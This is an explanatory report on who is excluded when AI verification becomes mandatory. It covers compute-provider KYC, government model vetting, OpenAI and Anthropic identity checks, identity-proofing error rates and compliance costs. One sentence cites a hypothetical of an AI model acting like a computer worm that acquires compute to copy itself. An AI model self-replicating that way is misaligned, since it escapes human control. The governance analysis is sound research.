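# Who is excluded when AI verification becomes mandatory

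## What would AI developers and users have to prove, and to whom?

In AI governance, verification means requiring people to prove who they are, and sometimes what they are doing, before they rent large amounts of computing power, release a model, use the most capable models or run an AI agent (a program that acts on someone's behalf). Governments have proposed such checks and begun to impose a few, and AI companies have run their own since 2025.

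OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reserves some of its advanced models for customers who pass an identity check run by an outside firm, Persona. The check uses identity proofing, which matches a person to an official document, often by comparing a selfie with the document's photograph. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, an April 2026 post on OpenAI's community forum, a solo developer called Chenchaohsun described submitting a Taiwanese national identity card, getting an "Identity Mismatch" and finding the verification page locked. The developer had a passport ready for a second try, but an OpenAI employee replied that the company did not support retries and that support staff could not reset the check. The older models would stay available, but the project needed the advanced ones. Chenchaohsun suspects that the check failed because the card was in Chinese and the account in English, but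 OpenAI gave no reason. Another independent developer, in the forum thread *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, saw a success message, then found the status "Identity rejected" on the settings page and had no access to GPT-5.

Nothing in either account suggests wrongdoing. Refusal is only the most visible way to lose access. A two-person company might pass a check and still be unable to pay for the paperwork, and a student might read the list of documents and never apply. The questions are therefore who fails, who cannot afford to comply and who stays away, and whether the safety gained is worth the advantage given to large organisations, which have the lawyers, company records and staff to handle the requirements. The worry about that advantage is called concentration, meaning that a market, or the ability to do research, gathers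 in fewer and larger organisations.

The debate involves four kinds of requirement, which differ in who does the checking. A developer could face several of them in one project.

### Checks on the customers of compute providers

Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Most developers rent it over the internet from compute providers such as Amazon Web Services or Google Cloud. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a seller to establish who a customer is, and sometimes who owns or controls it, before serving it. Banks have followed such rules for decades, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government extend them to compute providers.

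Egan and Heim's scheme would apply only to customers using more than a set amount of computation. They suggested starting at the amount used to train models like GPT-4, which by an estimate they cite cost $50 million to train, so only a handful of projects would have qualified in 2023. A company above the threshold would give its compute provider proof of incorporation, a tax number, and lists of its directors and board. It would also give the name, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and identity document number of each beneficial owner, meaning anyone who holds at least a quarter of the company or exercises substantial control over it. Finally, it would outline what the compute was for. The provider would report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile to the government, and would have to turn away those the government had barred. Egan and Heim expected the documents to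 be easy to produce, because customers already hold them for their banks. That is reasonable for an incorporated company with a bank account, and the high threshold was supposed to spare everyone else.

The US government's own proposal was much wider. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would require American providers to verify every foreign customer who opens an account for rented computing infrastructure, including free trials, with no minimum size. Applicants would give a legal name, an address, the places from which they will use the service, a means of payment, an email address and a telephone number, and the provider would log the IP addresses used to reach the account. Americans would be exempt once the provider was satisfied that they and all their beneficial owners were American. If a provider could not confirm a customer's identity, much would depend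 on its own written procedures, which would have to state when to refuse or close an account, when to allow restricted use while checks continued, and what redress the customer would have.

US law already requires one check on compute customers. Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, suppliers of advanced chips have needed a licence since 19 November 2026 if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of chip power. That is very roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres must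 investigate who owns and controls their customers, directly or indirectly. Those that already served such companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

Data centre operators cannot identify customers with a Chinese parent company without also asking customers that have none. A small firm in Kenya or Portugal could therefore be asked about its ownership, even though it is outside the narrow group being targeted.

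### Registration and approval of models

Here a public authority checks the developer. Under model registration, the developer files information with the authority and may then go ahead. Under model approval, nobody may release the model until the authority permits it, whether that is a formal rule or only how the system works in practice. A small developer can perhaps manage a form but not an open-ended wait.

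The United States shows how approval can arise without a law requiring it. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary testing process. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), developers give the government their models for up to 30 days of classified testing before wider release. Just Security, a forum for national-security law, stresses that the order creates no mandatory licensing and invokes no statute that could support it. Formally, a developer that declines the test may still release its model.

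Events that month made the paper look less reassuring. The Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing ..." (October 2026). Under pressure from the administration, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the federal government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company did not think this should become the long-term default. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that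 the arrangement is "voluntary" in name only, and the events of June support that conclusion, at least for the largest companies. It is much less clear whether a small lab would ever be treated the same way.

Other governments go further. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank, says in an opinion piece that China's government holds a veto over which AI products its citizens can use. The piece argues against federal vetting of AI in the US, and it is weak evidence for the details of Chinese law.

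### Identity checks for access to strong models

Chenchaohsun met the kind of verification in which the AI company checks its own customer. Vetted access is the practice of opening more capable or less restricted models only to users the company has checked. OpenAI began checking developers' documents in April 2025, according to *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

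According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, an individual needs an original, physical, unexpired identity document from a supported country and, if asked, a selfie. Scans, digital identity cards, mobile driving licences and student cards are not accepted. One person can verify only one account or organisation. A business may have to show its registered name and address, a tax or registration number, and proof that the applicant is authorised to act for it. Applicants who fail keep their existing access. No employee can override the result, and OpenAI does not explain individual decisions. The company has relaxed its rules on second attempts since April 2026, and a notice now tells applicants whether they can retry or appeal, which depends on the type of verification.

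Anthropic asks for much the same evidence, also through Persona, but is less clear about whom it asks. Its *Identity verification on Claude* says users may see a request when they use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports a narrower account from the company's spokesman, who said the checks apply to a small subset of users with flagged accounts and give them a way to appeal. Both descriptions can be true, but they would affect very different numbers of people. By October some Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, were reporting suspensions after a check. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was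 the cause.

A developer who fails one company's verification can try another company or use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without its maker's permission. How much the refusal hurts depends on how well those substitutes suit the developer's work.

### Credentials for AI agents

An agent credential is digital proof of which AI agent is acting, for whom and with what permission. The agent would present it to the service it is dealing with, such as a shop, bank, government website or compute provider. If the credential were missing or invalid, the service could refuse the transaction or limit what the agent may do. The issuer of the credential would presumably want to know who owns the agent, so a person or company would first have to prove their identity to the issuer.

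In 2023, Egan and Heim imagined a model that behaves like a computer worm and tries to acquire more compute to copy itself. They wanted providers to make sure that any such customer was a legitimate legal entity.

### Where each requirement stands

| Requirement | Who checks whom | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| KYC above a compute threshold (Egan and Heim) | Compute provider checks large customers | Proposal |
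| Identity checks on all foreign cloud customers (Department of Commerce) | US compute provider checks customer | Proposal of January 2024, not enacted as of March 2025 |
| Ownership checks tied to chip exports (Bureau of Industry and Security) | Data centres and chip exporters check customers | Law in force since 19 November 2026; public comments open until 19 January 2027 |
| Testing before release, and government vetting of early users (Brennan Center, RANE) | US government checks developers and some of their customers | Government practice without a statute |
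| Identity checks for advanced models or flagged accounts (OpenAI, Anthropic) | AI company checks user | Company policy |
| Proof of a legal entity behind an agent that rents compute (Egan and Heim) | Compute provider checks agent | Proposal |

### Why anyone wants these checks

The case for monitoring compute relies on more computation in training typically producing a more capable model. Egan and Heim note that the compute used in training had grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010, so the largest projects required a great many chips. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can see a customer approaching the threshold without reading its data or code. If they reported this to a government, it could learn of a dangerous project while it was still under way. Egan and Heim concede that some worrying models, including some relevant to biochemical weapons, need little compute and would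 fall below any sensible threshold.

A more specific aim is to enforce export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but for years its officials held that renting out the same chips over the internet was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces that position to a 2009 opinion. In IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), Congressman Josh Gottheimer complained of adversaries "simply renting what they can't buy". His bill, introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. The November rule addresses the same gap by requiring a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it fears that rented chips could be used to train models for cyber-espionage, disinformation and weapons development.

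Identity verification is also meant to help trace misuse. The Commerce Department wanted providers to keep identity records for at least two years after an account closes, so that investigators could request them. Anthropic tells its users that "being responsible with powerful technology starts with knowing who is using it." Verification also makes bans harder to evade. 新智元 interprets OpenAI's limit of one organisation per identity document as a barrier to people who register accounts in bulk, some of them to train rival models on the output.

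新智元 argues that once AI agents book flights, edit files and operate other people's software, the question of who gave the order becomes a legal one as well as a security one. A credential would help an injured party identify who gave it.

Some of these aims require checking far more people than others. Detecting a secret training run, or a Chinese company using a shell company, requires close scrutiny of a small number of very large customers. Tracing misuse requires identifying anyone who might misuse a model, which is nearly everyone, including people with small projects and unusual identity documents.

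### Small labs, academics and developers in the Global South

Three groups have the most to lose. Small labs are companies, non-profits and informal teams, including one-person teams, that build models or products on top of models without a legal or compliance department. Academics are researchers and students at universities and public institutes. Even with a respectable employer, they may lack a company registration, a corporate payment card or the authority to sign for the university. Developers in the Global South are those living in the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, whatever the size of their employer. Chinese developers are a separate case because American export controls are designed to exclude many of them.

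The groups overlap heavily. A doctoral student in Nairobi with a two-person start-up belongs to all three, and may have trouble with both documents and fees. Judging by the forum, Chenchaohsun, who has a Taiwanese card and no company, belongs only to the first. A firm's size and location can also compound each other. Under the November rule, advanced chips bound for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand now need a US licence, but a company headquartered in the United States can receive them there without one if the exporter files certain reports.

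## How does a check turn away someone who should pass?

OpenAI never told Chenchaohsun which part of the check had gone wrong. An identity check is usually a series of smaller tests, sometimes run by several companies, though the applicant experiences it as a single event. An honest person can fail any of these tests, and other people never reach the first one.

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the fullest official account of the steps in an identity check. The guidelines are for federal agencies and the companies that check identities for them. They do not bind OpenAI or Anthropic, but many non-governmental organisations look to them as a standard, according to Route Fifty's *NIST releases final digital identity guidelines after years of drafts* (2025). The example below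 applies the steps to a hypothetical freelance programmer who wants access to a restricted model.

### One application, step by step

Before anyone looks at the programmer's documents, an eligibility rule determines who may apply. OpenAI, for example, has a list of accepted countries and documents. NIST is more lenient because it accepts a mobile driving licence as evidence and lets each identity service set its own policy on expired documents.

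The programmer then photographs an identity document. The checker first has to work out which person the applicant claims to be. Marisol Cruz Cain of the US Government Accountability Office gives the example of one John Smith among thousands (*Identity Verification*, 2026). The checker compares the name, date of birth and document number with official records, such as those of a motor-vehicle department, and examines the image for signs of alteration. Problems can arise from a worn card, a blurred photograph, a recent change of name or a document from a country whose records the checker can't consult.

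The programmer then takes a selfie, and software compares it with the portrait on the document. A separate test, called liveness detection, looks for evidence that a living person is in front of the camera rather than a printed picture, a mask or an AI-generated video.

The fourth step is a risk review, which the programmer may not know is happening. The NIST guidelines require services to look for suspicious internet addresses, and recommend checking how long the applicant's phone or email account has existed, whether the number has recently moved to a new device, and whether the postal address is a virtual post-office box. These are sensible signs of fraud, but they can also apply to a student who moved abroad last month or a two-person company with no office.

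The service then decides, and it has a good reason to say little about why. A thief with stolen data could use a detailed refusal to find out which items were correct and fix the others, so the guidelines require services to keep failed applicants from learning which details matched official records. But this doesn't justify giving no explanation, because telling someone that a photograph was too dark, or that the service doesn't support a type of card, reveals nothing about anybody's records.

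The last step is the appeal. The guidelines require a complaint process that applicants can easily find and use. They recommend, but do not require, "trusted referees", trained staff who can weigh other evidence when the automatic process fails. Login.gov, the US government's shared sign-in service, sends people who cannot upload their card to a post office. At OpenAI, no employee can overturn the result.

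### Five routes to exclusion

The programmer could lose access in five ways, and only one of them shows up as an error by the checker.

| Route | What happens to the programmer | Does it count as a false rejection? |
|---|---|---|
| Barred by rule | The country or type of document is not on the accepted list | No, because the check worked as designed |
| Wrongly rejected | The programmer meets every rule, but software or a reviewer gets the document, face or risk signals wrong | Yes |
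| Priced out | A passport, a company registration or legal help costs more than the project can bear | No, because there is no complete application |
| Deterred from applying | The programmer reads the requirements and leaves, or gives up halfway | No |
| Refused through over-compliance | The provider could lawfully serve the programmer but decides that the risk or trouble is too great | Probably not, because the provider can record it as a business decision |

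The false rejection rate, the share of legitimate applicants whom a check turns away, is a poor measure of overall exclusion. A company could lower it by refusing documents that are hard for its software to process, but people who have only those documents would still have no access.

People who are deterred from starting a check are especially hard to count. NIST suggests that services track pass and failure rates, suspected fraud, user feedback, the time people take to finish and the time staff take to answer complaints. Nearly all of these measures cover only people who start the check. Someone who doesn't want to give a company a scan of their face, or who has read that a failed attempt is final, closes the page and leaves no record. People who planned to misuse the service and left because of the check go unrecorded too, so the measures miss some of the check's benefit as well as some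 of its harm.

Over-compliance means refusing more customers than the law requires. Providers do it because a regulator punishes them for accepting a prohibited customer, and nobody punishes them for a wrong refusal. Let *m* be the provider's profit from an honest customer, *L* its loss if it serves a prohibited one, and *p* the probability that this customer is prohibited. Serving the customer is profitable on average only if (1 − *p*) × *m* is greater than *p* × *L*, which means *p* must be below *m* / (*m* + *L*).

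Suppose, for illustration, that a provider would lose $1 million if a customer caused trouble. A freelancer who would bring in $200 of profit is worth serving only if the chance of trouble is below 1 in 5,000. For a large company that would bring in $200,000, the limit is 1 in 6. Investigating would often settle the doubt, but five hours of a compliance officer's time at $50 an hour costs $250, more than the freelancer will ever bring in. A provider that thinks this way will investigate the company and refuse the freelancer, even though it doesn't believe the freelancer is more dangerous.

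The provider doesn't count the freelancer's loss when it decides whom to accept. It does count its own lost profit, which is why providers don't refuse everyone, and a firm with strong competitors has more reason to be patient. But the penalties can be very large. The US chip rule of November 2026 threatens data centres with future export restrictions, which could matter far more than any one account to a business that depends on American chips. Banks have faced the same asymmetry for decades. AI companies that run checks as their own policy have no regulator to fear on this point, but their incentive is similar, because a misuse scandal hurts the company while a wrong refusal mostly hurts the applicant.

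### How often do checks reject honest people?

The best public measurement of a whole identity check is now a few years old. The US General Services Administration, which runs shared services for the federal government, studied whether remote checks would keep people from government benefits. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

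Between August 2023 and April 2024, the agency recruited people across the United States and its territories, and 3,991 of them finished the study. Using their own phones, they photographed an identity card and took a selfie for each of five commercial systems, in random order. Participants did not learn whether they had passed. Staff reviewed each transaction by hand to exclude fraudulent ones from the results, so a rejection was almost certainly a mistake.

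The five systems rejected 10.5, 14.3, 14.6, 15.8 and 53.1 per cent of these genuine people. The system with the 15.8 per cent rate rejected Black participants and people with the darkest skin tones more than 21.3 per cent of the time, which is beyond Fatima and colleagues' margin for chance. Another system rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants less often than other participants.

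The other systems may be less fair than they look, because the test for unfairness could miss large differences between groups. It flagged a group only if the group's failure rate fell outside a margin around the system's average, and the margins were wide because the groups were small. For the system that averaged 14.3 per cent, a group could have failed 22 per cent of the time without being flagged. Fatima and colleagues note that in three of the systems that passed this test for darker skin, the rate for the darkest tones was close to the upper limit.

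The study's rejection rates may be too low because it left out everyone who gave up partway, for technical or personal reasons, and those people may well have found the technology harder to use. The rates may also be too high, because a real applicant who fails may get another try, which the participants did not. The study did not separate rejections caused by a blurred card from those caused by a failed face match. It also did not report how many frauds each system caught, so a high rejection rate could mean that a system is strict or just that it works badly.

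Newer tests suggest that documents cause more of the trouble than faces do. In 2025, the US Department of Homeland Security tested the parts of the process separately at a facility in Maryland. It tested selfie-to-document matching with 1,632 volunteers and three models of phone, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten of 16 systems met the department's minimum standards and the best made very few mistakes, but three wrongly rejected more than half of genuine matches.

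Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that four of the seven systems tested rejected too many genuine documents to meet the minimum standard, and five accepted too many fakes. One system rejected over 97 per cent of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10 per cent of the fakes. Another rejected only 0.6 per cent of genuine documents but had a false acceptance rate, the share of applicants who should be refused but get through, of 13.79 per cent. A vendor can usually lower one error rate by letting the other rise, though the first system did badly on both.

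Twelve of the liveness detection systems needed only a selfie from the user. Eight of these met the standard for not rejecting real people, but only one met the standard for stopping attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

These results may not hold for applicants outside the United States. The Maryland document test used cards from Maryland and California, and the General Services Administration study recruited people with American cards, so neither shows whether a Kenyan or Taiwanese card would do better or worse. Neither agency named the vendors, so the rates cannot be attributed to Persona, which OpenAI and Anthropic use.

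The 2025 NIST guidelines allow face-matching software to reject at most 1 in 100 genuine matches and accept at most 1 in 10,000 false ones. Route Fifty reports that the final text dropped the mentions of equity in earlier drafts. The guidelines still require that no demographic group fare more than 25 per cent worse than the population overall. If software wrongly rejects 0.6 per cent of all users, for example, it may wrongly reject at most 0.75 per cent of any one group.

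The limits for documents are much looser. Software may reject up to 10 per cent of genuine documents and accept up to 10 per cent of fraudulent ones. A service that barely met both the document and face limits would turn away about 11 per cent of honest applicants, if the two errors were independent (1 − 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.109). That is slightly worse than the best system in the older study, and it excludes rejections from the liveness check and the risk review.

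Each added test gives an honest person another chance to fail, and there is steady pressure to add more. In May 2025 the General Services Administration disclosed that fraudulent accounts had passed Login.gov's checks and that it needed another layer of verification. Federal agencies had also complained about high failure rates. Officials put the failure rate during account creation at 30 to 40 per cent, according to Biometric Update's report on the Accountability Office's 2024 findings. Staff of the US Agency for International Development found that phone codes did not work in some countries. In July 2026 Cruz Cain told Congress that Login.gov still had no agreed timetable for fixing the problems agencies had reported.

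### Why rare abusers make errors expensive

Whether a 10 per cent error rate is tolerable depends heavily on how many applicants mean harm. Suppose 10,000 people apply for access to a model and 50 of them intend to misuse it. If the check has a false rejection rate of 10.5 per cent, the best figure in the older study, it turns away about 1,045 of the 9,950 legitimate applicants. If it also stops 40 of the 50 abusers, the company refuses about 26 legitimate people for every abuser it stops.

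In the example, the ratio depends more on the share of abusers than on anything else. The table keeps the error rates the same, with 80 per cent of abusers stopped, and varies only that share.

| Abusers among 10,000 applicants | Legitimate people refused | Abusers stopped | Refused per abuser stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,050 | 0.8 | 1,312 |
| 10 | 1,049 | 8 | 131 |
| 50 | 1,045 | 40 | 26 |
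| 100 | 1,040 | 80 | 13 |
| 500 | 998 | 400 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 945 | 800 | 1.2 |

The number of honest people refused barely changes between rows, because nearly all applicants are honest in every row, but the benefit shrinks as abuse becomes rarer. Nearly 12 per cent of applicants would have to be abusers for the check to refuse only one honest person per abuser. This favours checking groups where abuse is common, such as accounts a company has already flagged for good reason, over checking everybody.

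The check probably stops fewer than the assumed 80 per cent of abusers. Identity proofing establishes who someone is, so a person with a genuine passport and bad intentions passes easily. It mainly stops people who need to hide their identity, including those the company has already banned. Stopping the others depends on the risk review or on their fear of being traced later.

A ratio of 26 to 1 might also be acceptable if each abuser could do enormous damage and each refused person lost very little. If a wrong refusal cost the applicant $2,000 on average, the check in the example would have to prevent about $52,000 of harm per abuser stopped to offset the wrong refusals alone. Someone making a biological weapon could easily do that much harm, but a spammer would be much less likely to.

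The US Social Security Administration's experience was close to the case at the top of the table. In April 2025 it began running anti-fraud software on benefit claims made by telephone. Of more than 110,000 claims, two had a high probability of being fraudulent, according to an internal document described in Government Executive's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA — and found almost none* (2025). (DOGE was the Trump administration's cost-cutting team.) The software flagged fewer than 1 per cent of claims. If the true share was just under that, it flagged roughly 550 claims for each likely fraud. The agency had said that people it found suspicious would have to prove their identity in person. Other claimants were affected too, because the agency held claims for three days while the software ran, and processing of retirement claims slowed by 25 per cent. Nextgov/FCW reported that the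 agency soon dropped the hold.

Leland Dudek, the agency's former acting commissioner, replied that it had stopped 20,000 fraudulent attempts in 30 days. His figure covered the internet as well as the telephone, and all direct deposit transactions, so it does not contradict the smaller one. Fraudsters may also have heard about the software and stopped calling, in which case a count of flagged claims would miss them.

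If failures were independent, like rolls of a die, only 10.5 per cent of the people who failed once would fail a second attempt. In the example, allowing that attempt would reduce the number of legitimate people refused from 1,045 to about 110.

But many failures are not independent, because the applicant comes back with the same face, phone and card. In an earlier round of Homeland Security tests, how well document checkers performed depended on the phone and on which state had issued the card, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Liveness systems that asked users to do something, such as move their head, failed 9 per cent of people aged 18 to 45 and 20 per cent of those aged 46 and over.

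Suppose that 60 per cent of the 1,045 had a lasting problem and will fail every time, while the rest were unlucky. On a second attempt, the 627 with a lasting problem would fail again, along with about 44 who were unlucky twice. That would leave about 671 people excluded, six times as many as if errors were independent. The 60 per cent is a guess, and the studies above do not measure it.

Abusers also get a second attempt. If a fifth of the 40 whom the check had stopped now get through, it stops 32. The ratio improves only from 26 to 21, whereas it would have fallen to about 3 if the errors had been independent. An abuser may also have a better forgery by then. Retries help most when honest applicants can change something, as Chenchaohsun could, having a passport ready after the identity card failed. An appeal to a human reviewer could help some of the others if they use it.

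### Why compliance costs a small organisation more

Being priced out has its own arithmetic. The cost of a legal requirement, per customer checked or per model released, is

cost per customer or model = fixed cost / number served + variable cost

The fixed cost stays much the same however many customers there are. Many of the NIST guidelines' requirements add to it. An identity service must write down its procedures, assess privacy risks, run a fraud programme, train staff and have outsiders test its face-matching software. The variable cost is what each extra check adds, such as a vendor's fee.

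In an invented example, two compute providers each spend $300,000 a year on fixed compliance and $2 on each check. The total comes to $2.30 per customer for the large provider, which takes on a million customers a year, and $602 for the small one, which takes on 500. If an ordinary customer brings in $200 of profit, the requirement barely affects the large provider, but the small one has to raise its prices, drop its smaller customers or close.

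Real fixed costs can be much bigger. The General Services Administration allocated about $187 million in 2021 to improve Login.gov, partly for security and fraud prevention and partly to make it easier for agencies to adopt. That would come to $1.87 per user with 100 million users, or $187 with one million.

Small firms can hire a vendor to run their checks. If a vendor charged the small provider $5,000 a year and $4 a check, the provider's cost would fall from $602 per customer to $14. This is a strong reason to doubt that identity checks must ruin small providers, and it explains why even large AI companies use Persona. Hiring a vendor helps less with judgement. The vendor can match a face to a passport, but the provider still has to decide what to do about a customer whose ownership is unclear, and it answers to the regulator if it decides wrongly.

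Developers face the same formula when they have to register a model or get it approved. Suppose the legal and engineering work to set up documentation and testing procedures costs $40,000, and each model then costs another $5,000. A laboratory that releases 20 models a year pays $7,000 for each. A two-person company that releases one pays $45,000. If the laboratory has revenue of $1 billion and the company $150,000, compliance costs the laboratory 0.014 per cent of its revenue and the company 30 per cent.

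These figures apply only if every model needs the same work. If the law required far more testing of the most capable models, costing say $500,000 each, the large laboratory would pay about $502,000 per model, while the small company would still pay $45,000. Compliance would then take about 1 per cent of the laboratory's revenue. A large organisation can therefore pay more, both in total and per model, and still comply more easily.

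Individuals also have to spend a fixed amount of money and time on verification. A passport costs the same whether its owner uses it for one check or twenty, and finding out which documents a company accepts takes as long for a hobby project as for a profitable product. That money and time are harder to justify for a student who only wants to try a model for an afternoon.

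## What happened when AI companies began checking their customers?

OpenAI was screening its users well before it asked any of them for a passport. When it had about 100 million active users, it hired Persona to check new sign-ups against more than 100 sanctions and warning lists, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Honest users could pass without knowing they had been screened. In April 2025 the company added Verified Organization, a check that required people to take part, which honest users could fail because they had the wrong ID card or let a web page time out.

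Under OpenAI's original rules, a developer who wanted its advanced models through its API, the interface that lets other software call the models, had to show a government-issued document from a supported country. Each document could verify one organisation every 90 days, and OpenAI warned that some organisations might not qualify. It said it introduced the check because "a small minority of developers" deliberately broke its usage policies. Shortly before introducing the check, it had announced that it would remove accounts in China and North Korea that it suspected of surveillance and influence operations.

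OpenAI then extended the check to other products. After one of its conferences, a user on its developer forum complained that a cheaper image model and a visual tool for building agents now required it too. By late 2026 OpenAI was also verifying businesses that wanted to advertise with it. Anthropic introduced its own document check in 2026, and both companies set up stricter vetting for cybersecurity work.

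### The rules in December 2026

The two document checks differ mainly in what happens after a failure.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Documents it takes | Original passport, driving licence, state or national identity card, residence permit or employment authorisation card, from a supported country | Original passport, driving licence, state or national identity card, from "most countries" |
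| Digital cards and mobile driving licences | No | No |
| Second attempt | Only if the notice or product offers one | Several attempts within the check |
| Help from staff | None: results "cannot be manually overridden" | A form for people who have used up their attempts |
| Effect of failure on existing access | None | A failed photograph can be retaken, but Anthropic may ban an account after a check |

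Most people with a digital identity card presumably have a physical one too, so refusing digital cards probably annoys many more people than it excludes.

OpenAI's limit on how often a person can verify may matter more. OpenAI has replaced its 90-day rule with a flat limit of one account or organisation per person, and it warns that multiple attempts may lead to blocked access. A freelancer who keeps a separate OpenAI organisation for each of three clients can therefore verify only one of them. In a company with 50 employees, each employee could, in principle, verify a different organisation.

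Anthropic is more forgiving of a bad photograph than OpenAI, and tells applicants that better lighting or a different document fixes most failures. But it may ban an account after verification, for example if the owner is under 18 or opened the account from an unsupported location, and the owner then has to appeal. Russian passport holders have reported losing their accounts at this stage. Someone with a Claude account has more to lose from the check than an OpenAI customer who only wants to add a model.

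Passing verification doesn't always give a customer access. OpenAI's approval for one product or workspace may not carry over to another, and some features need a separate review. This may explain forum complaints from developers who were marked "Verified" but still could not use an image model, although some of them blamed a technical fault.

### What goes wrong, according to OpenAI's forum

The developer forum is the main public record of failures. In one thread, a developer in India described buying credits to use OpenAI's agent-building tool, then submitting three selfies and a PAN card (an Indian tax card). The system could not verify the developer and did not allow a second attempt. OpenAI's examples of accepted documents do not include PAN cards, so the refusal may have been correct. The developer had no way to tell, and asked whether it was a bug.

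Many of the other complaints concern expired sessions. An applicant opens the link to Persona and is interrupted, and the link then shows "Session expired" and never renews. In replies that developers pasted into the forum, OpenAI's support staff said they could not restart or extend a session, and that anyone who had started without finishing could not try again. These applicants never received a decision, so a rejection rate based on completed checks would not count them.

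Some unverified customers had already bought credits. They could still spend them on the models already available to them, but no longer on the model they had wanted. One developer complained of being "stuck with tokens I cannot use".

*Organization verification "Identity rejected" after successful verification flow (solo developer)* describes a developer who saw a success message and then "Identity rejected". According to the post, the photographs were clear, the account details matched the document, and nobody had used the document to verify another organisation in the previous 90 days. The reply came from another forum user, who guessed that the developer's region might be the problem and suggested contacting support.

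A whole company can be locked out after one employee fails a check. *Organization Verification Blocked after Identity Mismatch* describes a staff member who started the check from their own account, using a document that belonged to the person authorised to represent the business. The system correctly rejected the applicant because the face and the document did not match. The company's other account owners, including the authorised representative, then got a message that verification was "not available to your organization at this time". General support seemed unable to reset it, and the company could not publish the app it had planned.

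This mistake is easy to make in a small firm, where the engineer who has the account is often not the director who signs. A large firm might avoid it because somebody has written down who should do what.

Small organisations also had less chance of escaping a lockout. Several developers reported getting round an expired session by inviting a colleague to become an owner and verify instead, which a person working alone could not do. Some later reported that this workaround had stopped working.

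An AI compiled the forum's longest collection of complaints, which covers about two dozen threads, after a participant asked it to search for similar cases. The collection links to the threads and quotes support staff, so it is useful as an index, but it repeats the same threads under several headings, which makes the cases look more numerous than they are. The individual posts are better evidence, though they give only the customer's side and OpenAI rarely gives its own.

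The posts establish that sessions can expire for good, that one person's error can lock out an organisation, and that some refusals come without a reason. They can't show how often these failures happen, because people who pass in five minutes have no reason to post, and two dozen threads could come from 200 failures or 200,000. Many of the posts also date from before OpenAI changed its rules on second attempts.

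OpenAI removed access from an unstated number of individual accounts in Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, after correcting "a technical issue" in its verification process. It apologised and told those affected to apply again under the current eligibility rules, with no guarantee that they would regain access. Some of them may never have been eligible, but the rest had to pass a second check because of OpenAI's error.

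A rejection rate would settle much of this, and the companies must have the data to calculate one. Neither has included one in its published rules or programme announcements, or said how many people appeal and how many succeed. Both publish how many organisations they have admitted to their cybersecurity programmes.

### Why cybersecurity has a separate check

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. Security testers write exploits to prove that a flaw is real and that a repair works, while criminals write them to break into systems. Their requests to an AI model can be word for word the same, so a model given only the request has to refuse both or help both, unless vetting adds information about the person making it.

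OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to users with different levels of vetting. In its example, a user asked for an exploit for a flaw that had been public for five months. GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards refused and offered a tool for finding vulnerable versions of the software. For a vetted user, the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but it refused to attack a live address. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for more closely vetted users, ran the attack, which OpenAI had directed at a test service.

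GPT-5.5-Cyber was barely more capable than GPT-5.5. OpenAI had mainly trained it to refuse less, so in May 2026 vetted users mostly gained permission to do more, not a more capable model. That changed in November, when OpenAI announced *GPT‑6 Cyber* as a major advance in finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Only organisations that OpenAI has approved for that model can use it. Anthropic's equivalent is the Mythos line. *Claude Mythos 5.2* limits the current version to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, with a separate verification programme for the life scientists.

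OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that asking for identification and professional details is "not expected to prevent all potential misuse", so OpenAI also uses other safeguards, including monitoring. For the same reason, Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data, although organisations that already have an exemption for its strongest models may keep that exemption. A researcher without one who works on a client's confidential code must either let Anthropic store the work or not join.

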